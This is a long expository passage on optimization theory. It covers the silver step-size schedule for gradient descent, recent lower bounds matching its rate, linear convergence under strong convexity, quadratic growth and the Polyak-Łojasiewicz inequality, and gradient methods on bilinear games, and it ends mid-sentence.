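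Each of these steps is worse than 2/5 on its own, but they do badly on different functions. The short step makes too little progress where the function is flat, and the long one overshoots where it is steep. A convex function's curvature cannot change freely enough to make both steps do badly in turn. Altschuler and Parrilo call the combination hedging. For convex functions in general, *Provably Faster Gradient Descent via Long Steps* (2023) shows that alternating steps of 2.9/L and 1.5/L also beats the classical constant-step guarantee, even though their average, 2.2/L, would diverge as a constant step.

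### The silver schedule

Repeating a short pattern improves only the constant. To improve the exponent, Altschuler and Parrilo make the pattern longer as the number of steps grows. Their silver schedule takes its name from the silver ratio ρ = 1 + √2, or about 2.414. In multiples of 1/L, the schedule for one step is just √2. Given the schedule for 2^m − 1 steps, the next one consists of two copies of it with a step of 1 + ρ^{m−1} between them:

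- 1 step: √2
- 3 steps: √2, 2, √2
- 7 steps: √2, 2, √2, 3.41, √2, 2, √2

The next middle steps are 6.83, 15.1 and 35.0. In *Lower Bounds for Anytime Acceleration of Gradient Descent*, Tsai, Fatkhullin and colleagues (2026) note that a quarter of all the steps exceed 2/L, so gradient descent would diverge if it repeated any one of them.

The exponent follows from the total length of the steps. For 2^m − 1 steps the sizes add up to H = ρ^m − 1. This is true for one step, since ρ − 1 = √2. Joining two copies gives

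2(ρ^m − 1) + 1 + ρ^{m−1} = ρ^{m−1}(2ρ + 1) − 1 = ρ^{m+1} − 1,

because ρ² = 2ρ + 1. Doubling the number of steps therefore multiplies the total length by about 2.414 instead of 2, and H grows like k^p with p = log₂(1 + √2) ≈ 1.2716. On the Huber function the error then shrinks like 1/k^p.

The harder part was to show that no smooth convex function is much worse. A single long step can increase the function value, so the usual proof, which adds up the progress of each step, doesn't work. Altschuler and Parrilo join two copies of the proof for the shorter schedule, much as they join the schedules. This guarantees an error of at most LR²/(2k^p) when k + 1 is a power of two. *Accelerated Gradient Descent by Concatenation of Stepsize Schedules* (Zhang and Jiang, 2024) gives a way to join schedules that works for any number of steps.

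The guarantees compare as follows for L = R = 1:

| Method | Gap after 63 steps | Gap after 1,023 steps | Steps to guarantee 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, step 1/L | 0.0039 | 0.00024 | 250,000 |
| Gradient descent, best constant step | 0.0020 | 0.00012 | about 125,000 |
| Gradient descent, silver schedule | 0.0026 | 0.000074 | 32,767 |
| Accelerated gradient descent | 0.00046 | 0.0000019 | about 1,400 |
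| Optimized gradient method | 0.00023 | 0.00000095 | about 1,000 |

At 63 steps, the silver schedule's guarantee is still weaker than that of the best constant step size. Its better exponent gives it the stronger guarantee only in longer runs, although Altschuler and Parrilo report that later schedules improve the constant factor in the silver guarantee by a factor of almost 3.

The silver schedule also has to run to its end. On the quadratic x²/2, the first 31 steps reduce the distance to about 1.2% of its starting value, but the 32nd step, of size 35, increases it to 41%. The same 41% remains after the middle step of every silver schedule with at least seven steps. In *Open Problem* (2024), Kornowski and Shamir asked whether a single infinite schedule could beat 1/k in the anytime setting, meaning at every stopping time. *Anytime Acceleration of Gradient Descent* shows that one can, using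 a schedule built from silver blocks. Its guarantee is of order 1/k^1.119, where the exponent is 2p/(1 + p).

### Lower bounds for gradient descent alone

Altschuler and Parrilo conjectured that no schedule chosen in advance has a better exponent than p. Numerical results for small numbers of steps supported the conjecture, but at the start of 2026 no proof ruled out a much better exponent. *Gradient Descent Exponent*, an online list of known bounds, placed the best exponent between 1.271 and 2, where the 2 comes from the general lower bound for first-order methods.

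Tsai and colleagues made the first advance in July, for the anytime setting. They prove that if a schedule converges on all convex quadratics, the fraction of its steps larger than t is at most of order 1/√t, apart from a logarithmic term. Combined with a limit on the size of the long steps, this restricts the total length H and therefore the rate.

*A lower bound for stepsize-based acceleration of gradient descent* (Ma and Chen, August 2026) proved the first bound better than 1/k² for a fixed number of steps. GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, an OpenAI model, developed the proof under Ma and Chen's guidance. The proof tailors the hard function to the step-size schedule. It selects some of the long steps and keeps the gradient constant between them, as on the wall of a Huber function, so the shorter steps make slow progress. Each selected step carries the iterate into a new direction, where another wall begins.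 Tsai soon sharpened the estimate in an online note. *Improved Gradient Descent Lower Bounds Beyond Nesterov* (Ye and Liu, 2026) improved it again and extended it to negative step sizes, which help in some two-player games.

Jung, Cho and Yun (2026), in *Stronger Lower Bounds for (Non-)Anytime Acceleration of Gradient Descent*, replaced this function with a chain in which one-sided Huber functions link neighbouring coordinates, much as springs link the beads in Nesterov's chain. A day later, Ye and Liu, in their other paper, modified the links so that the path of gradient descent bends between the selected steps. This change brought the lower bound to the silver exponent, up to a factor that grows more slowly than any power of k.

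The remaining factor was unresolved, as was the exponent for schedules with negative steps. Jeong and Hong (2026), in *Silver rate is sharp for gradient descent*, credit Bell with reducing the factor to a power of log k for non-negative steps, and He and Cheng with reaching the silver exponent for steps of any sign. Jeong and Hong then removed the factor altogether. The table gives the exponent a in each lower bound of order 1/k^a, so smaller numbers are stronger results. An anytime entry means no single infinite schedule can have an error that shrinks faster than 1/k^a over all stopping times.

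| Result (2026) | Step sizes | Fixed number of steps | Anytime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsai and colleagues, 3 July | positive | – | 1.3334 |
| Ma and Chen, 12 August | non-negative | any a above 1.9319 | – |
| Tsai's note | positive | 1.7321 | – |
| Ye and Liu, 4 September | any sign | 1.6342 | 1.2408 |
| Jung and colleagues, 7 September | positive | 1.4500 | 1.1837 |
| Ye and Liu, 8 September | non-negative | 1.2716, up to a smaller factor | 1.1195, up to a smaller factor |
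| Bell | non-negative | 1.2716, up to a power of log k | – |
| He and Cheng | any sign | 1.2716, up to a smaller factor | 1.1195, up to a smaller factor |
| Jeong and Hong, November | any sign | 1.2716, up to a constant | – |

Jeong and Hong's theorem states that there is a constant c > 0 such that, for every k and every list of k real step sizes, the gap after k steps is at least cLR²/k^p for some convex L-smooth function. The silver guarantee has the same order, so the theorem settles the conjecture for a fixed number of steps.

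Their proof limits how many long steps a useful schedule can contain. If L = 1 and a schedule is guaranteed to reduce the distance to the solution by some fixed factor on every function whose curvature is at least 1/κ everywhere, then for any A up to κ, at most about k/A^{1/p} of its steps can have size A or more. The silver schedule reaches this limit, up to a constant.

We now set κ = (k + 1)^p. A schedule with too many long steps does not reduce the distance on some function in this class. A schedule within the limit has too few long steps to make much progress on a quadratic with curvature between 1/κ and 2/κ, so a fixed fraction of the distance remains. In either case, because the curvature is at least 1/κ, the remaining distance implies a function gap of order 1/κ, and so of order 1/k^p.

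By the same argument, gradient descent on strongly convex functions needs at least on the order of κ^0.786 steps for each further digit of accuracy, where κ is now the condition number. Liu and Ye (2026) had proved this for non-negative steps, up to a smaller factor, in *Silver Rate Is (Almost) Optimal for Gradient Descent*, a sequel on the strongly convex case. Constant steps need order κ, and momentum methods need order √κ. For κ = 10,000 and ignoring constants, each digit takes 10,000 steps with a constant step size, 1,400 with the silver schedule and 100 with momentum.

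Gradient descent reaches an exponent of 1.27 rather than 2 because it has no memory of past gradients. The optimized gradient method and the best schedules for gradient descent both make one query per step and use coefficients chosen in advance for a known L and k. But gradient descent fixes each gradient's weight once, whereas the optimized gradient method keeps increasing the weights of old gradients. The gradient at x₁₀, for example, enters x₁₁ with a weight of 2.7/L, and in a long run its weight rises towards 12.9/L. This requires storing only one extra vector, the previous y. In the comparison above, that vector reduces the number of steps needed to guarantee 10⁻⁶ from 32,767 to about 1,000. Jeong and Hong's theorem does not cover step sizes that respond to the gradients, such as Polyak's, so the exponent 1.27 is not a proven limit for them.

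## Strong convexity and the weaker conditions that give linear rates

The bounds so far allow functions with no minimum curvature. If every function in a class is strongly convex with the same μ, gradient descent converges linearly on the whole class, and momentum makes the rate faster.

### Guarantees under strong convexity

On a quadratic, a gradient step of size η multiplies the error along a direction of curvature λ by 1 − ηλ. With curvatures between μ and L, the worst factor is the larger of |1 − ημ| and |1 − ηL|, and the step size 2/(L + μ) makes the two equal. Weissmann (2026), in *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods*, shows that the resulting factor holds for every L-smooth, μ-strongly convex function, quadratic or not:

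‖x_k − x*‖ ≤ ((κ − 1)/(κ + 1))ᵏ ‖x₀ − x*‖.

For large κ the factor is about 1 − 2/κ, so it takes about (κ/2) ln(1/ε) steps to reduce the distance to a fraction ε of its starting value.

Accelerated gradient descent has a version for this class, in which the momentum coefficient stays at (√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1) instead of growing towards 1. For a starting distance R, Chen gives the guarantee

f(x_k) − f* ≤ ((L + μ)/2) R² (1 − 1/√κ)ᵏ,

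which means order √κ ln(1/ε) steps. The blog post *Nesterov’s Accelerated Gradient Descent for Smooth and Strongly Convex Optimization* explains why this matters in machine learning. There the strong convexity often comes from a small penalty on large parameters, and 1/μ can be as large as the number of training examples. With L = 1 and a million examples, √κ is a thousand.

The 1/k² guarantee for smooth convex functions is enough to give a rate of this kind. After k = √(8κ) steps of the accelerated method with its growing momentum, the gap is at most 2LR²/k² = μR²/4. Strong convexity makes R² at most 2/μ times the initial gap, so the gap has at least halved. If the method then restarts from its current point with zero momentum, the gap at least halves again over the next √(8κ) steps. For κ = 10,000, each halving takes 283 steps.

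An older momentum method, Polyak's heavy ball, looks even better on quadratics. It adds a multiple of the previous move to an ordinary gradient step:

x_{k+1} = x_k − α∇f(x_k) + β(x_k − x_{k−1}).

With the best α and β, heavy ball's error on a quadratic eventually shrinks by a factor close to (√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1) per step, or about 1 − 2/√κ. The same tuning can fail on other strongly convex functions. One of Weissmann's exercises uses a function of one variable with its minimum at 0 and a curvature of 25, except between 1 and 2, where the curvature is 1. With the parameters for κ = 25, heavy ball can cycle forever through the points 0.65, −1.80 and 2.12. Nearby starting points lead to the same cycle, because small deviations from it die out.

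### The matching lower bound

Nesterov's lower bound for strongly convex functions uses the chain of beads again, with an extra spring that pulls each bead towards height 0. In Chen's notes the function is

f(x) = ((L − μ)/8)(xᵀAx − 2x[1]) + (μ/2)‖x‖²,

where A is the same matrix as before. The chain now has infinitely many beads and no right-hand peg. The extra springs make f μ-strongly convex, and they pull only on their own beads, so each gradient still reveals at most one new bead. A span method that starts at zero has therefore moved at most the first k beads after k steps.

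At the minimum the forces on every bead balance, which gives

x[i−1] − 2((κ + 1)/(κ − 1)) x[i] + x[i+1] = 0,

with x[0] = 1 for the left peg. The solution that dies away along the chain is x*[i] = qⁱ, where q = (√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1). Where the earlier chain had a straight ramp, this one has heights that decay geometrically. The beads beyond the k-th account for a fraction q²ᵏ of the sum of squared heights, and all of them are still at 0 in x_k. Hence, for every k and every span method,

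‖x_k − x*‖ ≥ ((√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1))ᵏ ‖x₀ − x*‖.

No finite chain could give this bound for every k, because conjugate gradient minimises any quadratic of n variables in at most n steps. With a peg at the right-hand end, the heights would also no longer form an exact geometric sequence. Weissmann points out that the infinite chain has a drawback, because its function is defined on infinite sequences with a finite sum of squares, where even the gradient needs a more general definition.

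Without the extra springs, an infinite chain would have no minimiser at a finite distance, because a longer ramp of beads would always give a lower f. So the 1/k² bound uses a different chain for each k, while under strong convexity a single chain is hard for every k.

For κ = 10,000, each further digit of accuracy in the distance takes about 11,500 steps with gradient descent. Accelerated gradient descent needs at most about 460, and the lower bound requires at least 115, so the accelerated method is within a factor of about four of the best possible. *On the oracle complexity of smooth strongly convex minimization* closes this gap when distance measures the error, by proving a lower bound that exactly matches the guarantee of a known method.

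### Lower bounds in a fixed number of variables

The classical lower bound for problems in n variables applies only to about the first n steps, but gradient descent can need thousands of steps on two variables if κ is large. *On Lower and Upper Bounds for Smooth and Strongly Convex Optimization Problems* (Arjevani, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir, 2015) obtains bounds that cover such cases by restricting the method instead of adding variables.

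Many methods, when applied to a quadratic ½xᵀHx + bᵀx, compute each iterate from the previous p iterates by a fixed linear rule:

x_k = C₁x_{k−1} + … + C_p x_{k−p} + Nb.

The matrices C₁, …, C_p and N may depend on H but not on k. Arjevani and colleagues call these methods p-SCLI, short for p-stationary canonical linear iterative. Gradient descent has p = 1, with C₁ = I − ηH and N = −ηI. Heavy ball and accelerated gradient descent with constant momentum have p = 2. Conjugate gradient is not p-SCLI because its coefficients change at every step.

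The main argument needs only one variable. Let the curvature be a, and let N = −s for a fixed number s, which for gradient descent is the step size. The error e_k then obeys

e_k = c₁e_{k−1} + … + c_p e_{k−p},

and in the long run it shrinks by a factor ρ per step, where ρ is the largest absolute value among the roots of P(z) = zᵖ − c₁zᵖ⁻¹ − … − c_p. For the method to converge to the correct solution −b/a, P(1) must equal sa. But P(1) is also the product of the distances from 1 to the p roots. Since no root has absolute value above ρ, each distance lies between 1 − ρ and 1 + ρ, so

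(1 − ρ)ᵖ ≤ sa ≤ (1 + ρ)ᵖ.

A method for the whole class has to use the same s when a = μ and when a = L. If ρ is the worse of its two factors, dividing one inequality by the other gives κ ≤ ((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ))ᵖ, or

ρ ≥ (κ^{1/p} − 1)/(κ^{1/p} + 1).

For p = 1, this is the factor of gradient descent with the best constant step. For p = 2, it is Nesterov's factor. The infinite chain already gave that factor, but it now holds in a single variable and for any number of steps. With two or more variables, a single quadratic with curvatures μ and L is hard for every method of this kind.

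For p = 3 the formula allows order κ^{1/3} steps, which seems to contradict Nesterov's bound. Arjevani and colleagues show that methods achieving the formula's rate exist for every p. But computing their coefficients requires first finding the curvatures of H and their directions, which is at least as hard as finding the minimum. They conjectured that methods whose coefficients are easy to compute cannot take fewer than order √κ steps, whatever p is.

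Arjevani and Shamir (2016), in *On the Iteration Complexity of Oblivious First-Order Optimization Algorithms*, proved that methods whose coefficients depend only on μ, L and the step number need order √κ ln(1/ε) steps on strongly convex functions and order √(L/ε) on smooth convex ones. These bounds hold for every p and in any number of variables. Bisection is faster in one variable because its next query depends on the sign of the last gradient.

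The same paper shows that if the coefficients of such a method depend only on L, the method cannot guarantee a number of steps that grows more slowly than order κ. Gradient descent with step size 1/L achieves order κ, so it benefits from whatever strong convexity the function has without an estimate of μ. Accelerated gradient descent needs an estimate, and can lose its advantage if the estimate is poor. For example, when L = 1 and μ = 0.01, gradient descent takes order 100 steps per digit of accuracy. An accelerated method tuned to an estimate of μ = 0.0001 also takes order √(1/0.0001) = 100.

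Arjevani and Shamir then use restarting to prove a limit for methods with constant coefficients. Suppose such a method guaranteed an error of order 1/kᵃ on smooth convex functions. With restarting, it would need order κ^{1/a} steps per digit of accuracy on strongly convex functions. But restarting resets only the schedule of coefficients, so it doesn't change a method whose coefficients are constant. The original method would therefore achieve κ^{1/a} without using μ, which is impossible for a above 1. A method with constant coefficients can do no better than 1/k on smooth convex functions, so the 1/k² rate requires coefficients that change over time.

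### The hard functions are strongly convex

Every finite chain in the proof of the 1/k² bound is strongly convex, so strong convexity alone does not make a function easy to minimise.

The matrix of second derivatives of the original chain is (L/4)A. To find its curvatures, arrange the beads in a wave, v[i] = sin(iθ), with θ = jπ/(n + 1) for a whole number j from 1 to n. The wave is zero at both ends, where i is 0 or n + 1. Since sin((i − 1)θ) + sin((i + 1)θ) = 2 cos θ sin(iθ), multiplying the wave by A gives

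Av = (2 − 2 cos θ)v = 4 sin²(θ/2)v.

The n waves are perpendicular to one another, so the curvatures of the chain are exactly

L sin²(jπ/(2(n + 1))), for j = 1, …, n.

The smallest belongs to j = 1, a single arch in which neighbouring beads have almost the same height and the springs between them barely stretch. The largest belongs to j = n, where neighbouring beads lie on opposite sides of zero. With 99 beads and L = 1, the curvatures range from 0.000247 to 0.99975, so κ is about 4,052. Longer chains have the following values:

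| Beads n | Steps k for which the chain is hard | Smallest curvature (L = 1) | κ | Factor (√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4 | 0.0245 | 40 | 0.727 |
| 99 | 49 | 0.000247 | 4,052 | 0.969 |
| 999 | 499 | 0.00000247 | 405,000 | 0.9969 |
| 9,999 | 4,999 | 0.0000000247 | 40,500,000 | 0.99969 |

Gradient descent and the momentum methods converge linearly on each of these functions. This does not contradict the 1/k² bound, because the linear rate is too slow to help within k steps. For a long chain, √κ is about 2(n + 1)/π, and the theorem sets n = 2k + 1, so √κ is about 1.27(k + 1). In k steps, the factor in the last column therefore reduces the distance only to about a fifth of its starting value, however large k is. On the 99-bead chain, the linear guarantee for accelerated gradient descent becomes better than the 1/k² guarantee only after about 750 steps.

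As n grows, the smallest curvature falls towards zero like 1/n². For any factor below 1, convergence on a long enough chain is slower than that factor implies, so no single linear rate holds for all the chains, let alone all smooth convex functions.

Requiring a minimum curvature excludes the long chains. If the condition number κ is at most 10,000, the longest chain in the class has 156 beads, and the 1/k² lower bound applies only for the first 77 steps. For longer runs, a linear rate is possible, and the lower bound with the factor (√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1) applies instead.

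### Linear rates without strong convexity

Conversely, a function can allow a linear rate without being strongly convex. For f(x₁, x₂) = ½x₁², a gradient step of size η multiplies x₁ by 1 − η and leaves x₂ unchanged. Any η between 0 and 2 therefore gives linear convergence to the line of minimisers, x₁ = 0. The zero curvature along x₂ doesn't slow convergence, because changing x₂ doesn't change the function's value.

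Least squares with fewer equations than unknowns works the same way. The function ½‖Bx − d‖² is flat along every direction that B sends to zero, so it is not strongly convex. Its gradient, Bᵀ(Bx − d), is a combination of the rows of B, which are perpendicular to the flat directions, so gradient descent never moves along those directions. In the directions it can move, the curvature lies between the squares of the smallest non-zero and the largest singular values of B, and the ratio of these squares replaces κ.

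For the single equation x₁ + x₂ = 2, the function is ½(x₁ + x₂ − 2)². From (0, 0), a step of size ¼ leads to (½, ½), halfway to the solution (1, 1), and each later step halves the remaining distance. From (3, 0), the method converges just as fast to a different solution, (2.5, −0.5). Both are the solutions nearest to their starting points.

Nesterov's result that no span method can guarantee a residual shrinking faster than 1/k also concerns linear equations. The result assumes no lower limit on the non-zero singular values, so the proof can make them as small as necessary. If there is such a limit, the residual shrinks at a linear rate, whether or not the equations determine x completely.

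### Quadratic growth and the Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality

Two conditions extend these examples to functions that are not quadratic. A function has quadratic growth if, for some μ above zero and every x,

f(x) − f* ≥ (μ/2) dist(x)²,

where dist(x) is the distance from x to the nearest minimiser. The function satisfies the Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality, named after Boris Polyak and Stanisław Łojasiewicz, if

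‖∇f(x)‖² ≥ 2μ(f(x) − f*).

Quadratic growth means the function rises at least quadratically with distance from its set of minimisers. The Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality means the gradient is large wherever the function value is well above the minimum. Neither condition requires a unique minimiser.

Drusvyatskiy and Lewis (2016), in *Error bounds, quadratic growth, and linear convergence of proximal methods*, give the example (max{|x| − 1, 0})², which is the squared distance from x to the interval [−1, 1]. It satisfies both conditions with μ = 2 but is not strongly convex, because it is zero on the whole interval. The function x⁴/4 fails both conditions because, close enough to 0, its value is smaller than any positive multiple of x², and its squared gradient x⁶ is smaller than any positive multiple of x⁴.

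The Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality gives a very short proof of linear convergence. On an L-smooth function, a gradient step of size 1/L lowers the value by at least ‖∇f(x)‖²/(2L). By the inequality, this is at least μ/L times the current gap. Therefore

f(x_{k+1}) − f* ≤ (1 − μ/L)(f(x_k) − f*).

Weissmann gives the proof for any step size up to 1/L. It does not use convexity, so the result also covers some nonconvex functions. For example, x² + 3 sin² x has negative curvature around π/2, but it satisfies the inequality with μ = 0.17, so gradient descent converges linearly to its minimum at 0.

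Strong convexity implies the Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality with the same μ. To see this, take the strong convexity inequality

f(y) ≥ f(x) + ∇f(x)ᵀ(y − x) + (μ/2)‖y − x‖²

and minimise both sides over y. The left side becomes f* and the right side becomes f(x) − ‖∇f(x)‖²/(2μ).

The Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality in turn implies quadratic growth with the same μ. Away from the minimisers, the inequality makes the slope of √(f − f*) at least √(μ/2). The path of steepest descent from x therefore reaches a minimiser within a length of √(2(f(x) − f*)/μ). The distance from x to the nearest minimiser is at most this length, which is the quadratic growth condition.

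For convex functions, the converse of the last implication also holds, with a worse constant. As Drusvyatskiy and Lewis show, convexity gives f(x) − f* ≤ ‖∇f(x)‖ dist(x), and combining this with quadratic growth gives dist(x) ≤ (2/μ)‖∇f(x)‖. Substituting the second bound into the first gives the Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality with μ/4 in place of μ. Without convexity, the converse can fail. For example, x² + 10 sin² x grows at least as fast as x², but it has local minima away from 0 where gradient descent can get stuck.

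These conditions may hold only near the solution. If quadratic growth holds wherever the gap is at most ν, Drusvyatskiy and Lewis show that gradient descent reaches that region within LR²/(2ν) steps, by the usual 1/k guarantee, and converges linearly from then on. The Huber function is an example.

### What Necoara, Nesterov and Glineur proved

*Linear convergence of first order methods for non-strongly convex optimization* (Necoara, Nesterov and Glineur, 2015) weakens strong convexity in stages for convex functions. Strong convexity requires an inequality to hold for every pair of points x and y, whereas the weaker conditions compare each point only with its nearest minimiser. The strongest of them, quasi-strong convexity, keeps the same inequality but requires it only when y is the minimiser nearest to x. The weakest is quadratic growth.

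Quasi-strong convexity holds for every function of the form g(Bx), where g is smooth and strongly convex and B is any non-zero matrix. Least squares is the case g(z) = ½‖z − d‖². Without constraints, the quasi-strong convexity constant is the strong convexity constant of g times the square of the smallest non-zero singular value of B. A similar result holds when x must satisfy linear inequalities, but the constant then also depends on the constraints.

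Here κ is L divided by the constant in the relevant condition. With step size 1/L, each step of gradient descent multiplies the squared distance to the solutions by at most (κ − 1)/(κ + 1) under quasi-strong convexity, and by at most κ/(κ + 1) under quadratic growth alone.

Necoara and colleagues also show that quadratic growth is necessary. Suppose that, from every x, a gradient step of size 1/L reduces the distance to the solutions by at least a factor β below 1. The step must then have a length of at least (1 − β) dist(x). A step of length s lowers f by at least (L/2)s², and f cannot fall below f*, so

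f(x) − f* ≥ (L/2)(1 − β)² dist(x)².

This is quadratic growth with the constant L(1 − β)². Quadratic growth is therefore necessary and sufficient for gradient descent with this constant step to have such a linear rate. With other step sizes, gradient descent can converge linearly without quadratic growth, as it does on x⁴/4 with Polyak's rule.

Momentum also speeds up convergence under these weaker conditions. On unconstrained problems of the form g(Bx), accelerated gradient descent with constant momentum brings the gap after k steps to at most 2(1 − 1/√κ)^k times its initial value. Under quadratic growth alone, Necoara and colleagues restart the method every 2e√κ steps, and each run divides the gap by at least e². For κ = 10,000, the gap falls to about a seventh or less every 544 steps.

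### A floor on conditioning

A common linear rate therefore depends on a bound on conditioning that holds across the whole class, such as a fixed μ in the quadratic growth condition. Functions can satisfy such a bound without being strongly convex, and a class may lack one even if every function in it is strongly convex. The table shows which of four classes with the same L have a linear rate that does not get worse as the number of variables grows.

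| Class | Every function strongly convex? | Common floor? | Common linear rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex functions with a fixed μ | yes | yes | yes |
| Nesterov's chains of every finite length | yes | no | no |
| Underdetermined least squares, with non-zero singular values of at least √μ | no | yes | yes |
| All smooth convex functions | no | no | no |

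## How two-player bilinear games reach linear rates

In the game xy, neither player's loss has any curvature, yet extragradient converges to the solution at a linear rate. This is again because the conditioning is bounded, but in a bilinear game the bound applies to the coupling between the players, not to the curvature of each player's own loss.

### Rotation and complex eigenvalues

For a single function, the order of differentiation makes no difference, so the matrix of second derivatives is symmetric and its eigenvalues are real. A game's Jacobian contains derivatives of several losses, so it need not be symmetric. When two players choose x and y, one off-diagonal block holds the change in the first player's gradient as y varies, and the other holds the change in the second player's gradient as x varies. If the first player minimises f(x, y) and the second maximises it, the second player's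 loss is −f, and each block is the negative transpose of the other.

A matrix that is not symmetric can have complex eigenvalues. Consider the game

f(x, y) = (ε/2)x² + xy − (ε/2)y².

The game's vector field is (εx + y, εy − x). Its Jacobian, with rows (ε, 1) and (−1, ε), has eigenvalues ε ± i. If both players move continuously against their own gradients, the real part makes their distance to the solution at the origin shrink like e^(−εt), and the imaginary part makes the point (x, y) rotate around it at one radian per unit of time. When ε = 0, the field (y, −x) is at right angles to the position (x, y), so only the rotation remains and the players circle the solution forever.

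*Negative Momentum for Improved Game Dynamics* (Gidel, Askari Hemmat and colleagues, 2019) calls a game purely adversarial if all its eigenvalues are imaginary and purely cooperative if they are all real and positive. Bilinear games are purely adversarial, and strongly convex minimisation is purely cooperative.

Rotation slows gradient methods even when there is also a pull toward the solution. Zhang (2021), in *Differentiable Games*, gives the example ½x² + 10xy − ½y², with eigenvalues 1 ± 10i. A simultaneous gradient step of size η by both players multiplies the squared distance to the solution by (1 − η)² + 100η². The method diverges for any η above 2/101. The best choice, 1/101, removes only about 1% of the squared distance per step, so each further digit of accuracy takes about 460 steps. Without the coupling term 10xy, a single step of size 1 would reach the solution.

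### The game xy in numbers

In simultaneous gradient descent-ascent, both players move at once:

x′ = x − ηy, y′ = y + ηx.

Squaring and adding gives x′² + y′² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²). Each step is tangent to the circle centred at the origin that passes through the current point, so it ends outside that circle. With η = 0.1, the squared distance from the origin grows by 1% per step, and after 1,000 steps the players are about 145 times as far from the origin as they were at the start. A smaller step size slows the divergence but does not prevent it.

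In the alternating version, y responds to the new x:

x′ = x − ηy, y′ = y + ηx′.

Expanding the squares shows that the step leaves x² + y² − ηxy unchanged. For η below 2, the level curves of this quantity are ellipses around the origin, so the players stay on one ellipse and never converge. From (1, 0) with η = 0.1, their distance from the origin stays between 0.976 and 1.026.

The average of the alternating iterates converges. Each step changes x by −ηy, so the sum of the y values over T steps is the total change in x divided by −η. That change is bounded, so the average of y shrinks like 1/T, as does the average of x. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) proves a rate of the same order for bilinear games with an equilibrium in the interior of the players' allowed choices. This rate is sublinear. Averaging does not help simultaneous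 updates, because their iterates grow geometrically.

Extragradient first computes the trial point (x − ηy, y + ηx). The field there is (y + ηx, ηy − x), and using it to update from the original point gives

x′ = (1 − η²)x − ηy, y′ = (1 − η²)y + ηx.

Each step now multiplies the squared distance by (1 − η²)² + η² = 1 − η² + η⁴. This factor is below 1 for every η between 0 and 1, and is smallest at η² = ½, where it equals ¾. With η = ½ it is 0.8125, and its square root is the factor of 0.90 quoted at the start for the distance.

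The improvement comes from the way the field changes between the two points. For a linear field v(w) = Jw, the extragradient step is

w′ = w − ηJw + η²J²w.

In the game xy, J²w = −w, so the term η²J²w in the extragradient update equals −η²w and pulls w towards the solution, even though J itself only rotates w. In minimisation, the same term makes extragradient slightly slower than plain gradient descent when steps are small. Along a direction of curvature λ, each extragradient step multiplies the error by 1 − ηλ + η²λ², whereas a gradient descent step multiplies it by 1 − ηλ.

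Extragradient also approximates the older proximal point method, which uses the gradient at the point where the step will end: w′ = w − ηv(w′). On the game xy, a proximal point step divides the squared distance to the solution by 1 + η², the same factor by which a simultaneous update multiplies it, so the method converges for every step size. But each step requires solving an equation for w′. Extragradient avoids this by using its trial point as a guess at w′. It multiplies the squared distance by 1 − η² + η⁴, which differs from the proximal point factor, 1/(1 + η²) = 1 − η² + η⁴ − …, only from the η⁶ term onward.

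### A general coupling matrix

Now let the objective be xᵀAy, where A is a square invertible matrix. The field is (Ay, −Aᵀx). The singular value decomposition of A supplies perpendicular axes for x, and separate ones for y, in which the objective becomes

σ₁x₁y₁ + σ₂x₂y₂ + … + σₙxₙyₙ.

The numbers σᵢ are the singular values of A, all positive. The game is therefore n independent copies of xy that rotate at different speeds, and the Jacobian's eigenvalues are ±iσᵢ. In the i-th copy, a step of size η acts like a step of size ησᵢ in the game xy.

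For extragradient, the squared distance in each copy shrinks by the factor 1 − η²σ² + η⁴σ⁴. With η = 1/(√2 σ_max), the copy with the largest singular value has the factor ¾ and the copy with the smallest is the slowest. For the whole game the factor is at most

1 − σ_min²/(4σ_max²).

Azizian and colleagues give the same form, with 64 in place of 4, for a smaller step size and a wider family of methods.

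The smallest singular value takes the place of strong convexity through one inequality. At a distance ‖w − w*‖ from the solution, the field satisfies

‖v(w)‖ ≥ σ_min‖w − w*‖.

A μ-strongly convex function satisfies the same inequality with its gradient on the left and μ on the right. In both cases, the gradient cannot be small far from the solution. In a game, this can hold even when neither player's loss is curved in that player's own variables, because each player's gradient depends on the other player's distance from equilibrium.

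Let κ be the ratio of the largest to the smallest magnitude of the Jacobian's eigenvalues, which here is σ_max/σ_min. Extragradient needs on the order of κ² ln(1/ε) steps to reduce the distance to the solution to a fraction ε of its initial value. It therefore converges at a common linear rate on any class of bilinear games with a common bound on κ. If the class allows σ_min to be arbitrarily small, the guaranteed number of steps grows without limit, as it did for Nesterov's chains.

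If A is invertible, linear terms such as bᵀx + cᵀy merely shift the solution. If A is singular or not square, the method still converges to the nearest equilibrium as long as one exists, and the smallest non-zero singular value determines the rate, as in underdetermined least squares.

### Optimistic gradient

The optimistic gradient method avoids extragradient's second query by reusing the previous gradient:

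w_{t+1} = w_t − 2ηv(w_t) + ηv(w_{t−1}).

If the latest change in the gradient continues, then 2v(w_t) − v(w_{t−1}) predicts the next gradient, as the trial step does in extragradient.

On the game xy, for η up to ½, the squared distance shrinks in the long run by the factor

(1 + √(1 − 4η²))/2.

At η = ½ this factor is ½, which is better than extragradient's best factor of ¾, and each step takes half as many queries. However, the method diverges once η exceeds 1/√3 (about 0.577), while extragradient converges for any η below 1. For a general A with η = 1/(2σ_max), the slowest copy has a factor of about 1 − σ_min²/(4σ_max²) when σ_min is much smaller than σ_max, so the number of steps is again of order κ².

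### Negative momentum

In minimisation, the momentum coefficient β, which multiplies the previous move, is positive. In a game that rotates, the previous move points roughly along the tangent, so continuing it carries the players outwards. A negative β subtracts part of the previous move and pulls them inwards. Gidel and colleagues worked out when this is enough for convergence on unconstrained bilinear games:

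| Order of updates | Positive momentum | No momentum | Negative momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | diverges | diverges | diverges |
| Alternating | diverges (conjecture) | stays bounded, does not converge | converges linearly |

The entries differ in how well they are supported. The result for alternating updates with positive momentum is a conjecture supported by experiments. For simultaneous updates with negative momentum, the theorem covers only β between −1/16 and 0. For other values of β, Gidel and colleagues computed the growth factors numerically and found none below 1.

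Their convergent method alternates the updates and gives momentum to only one player:

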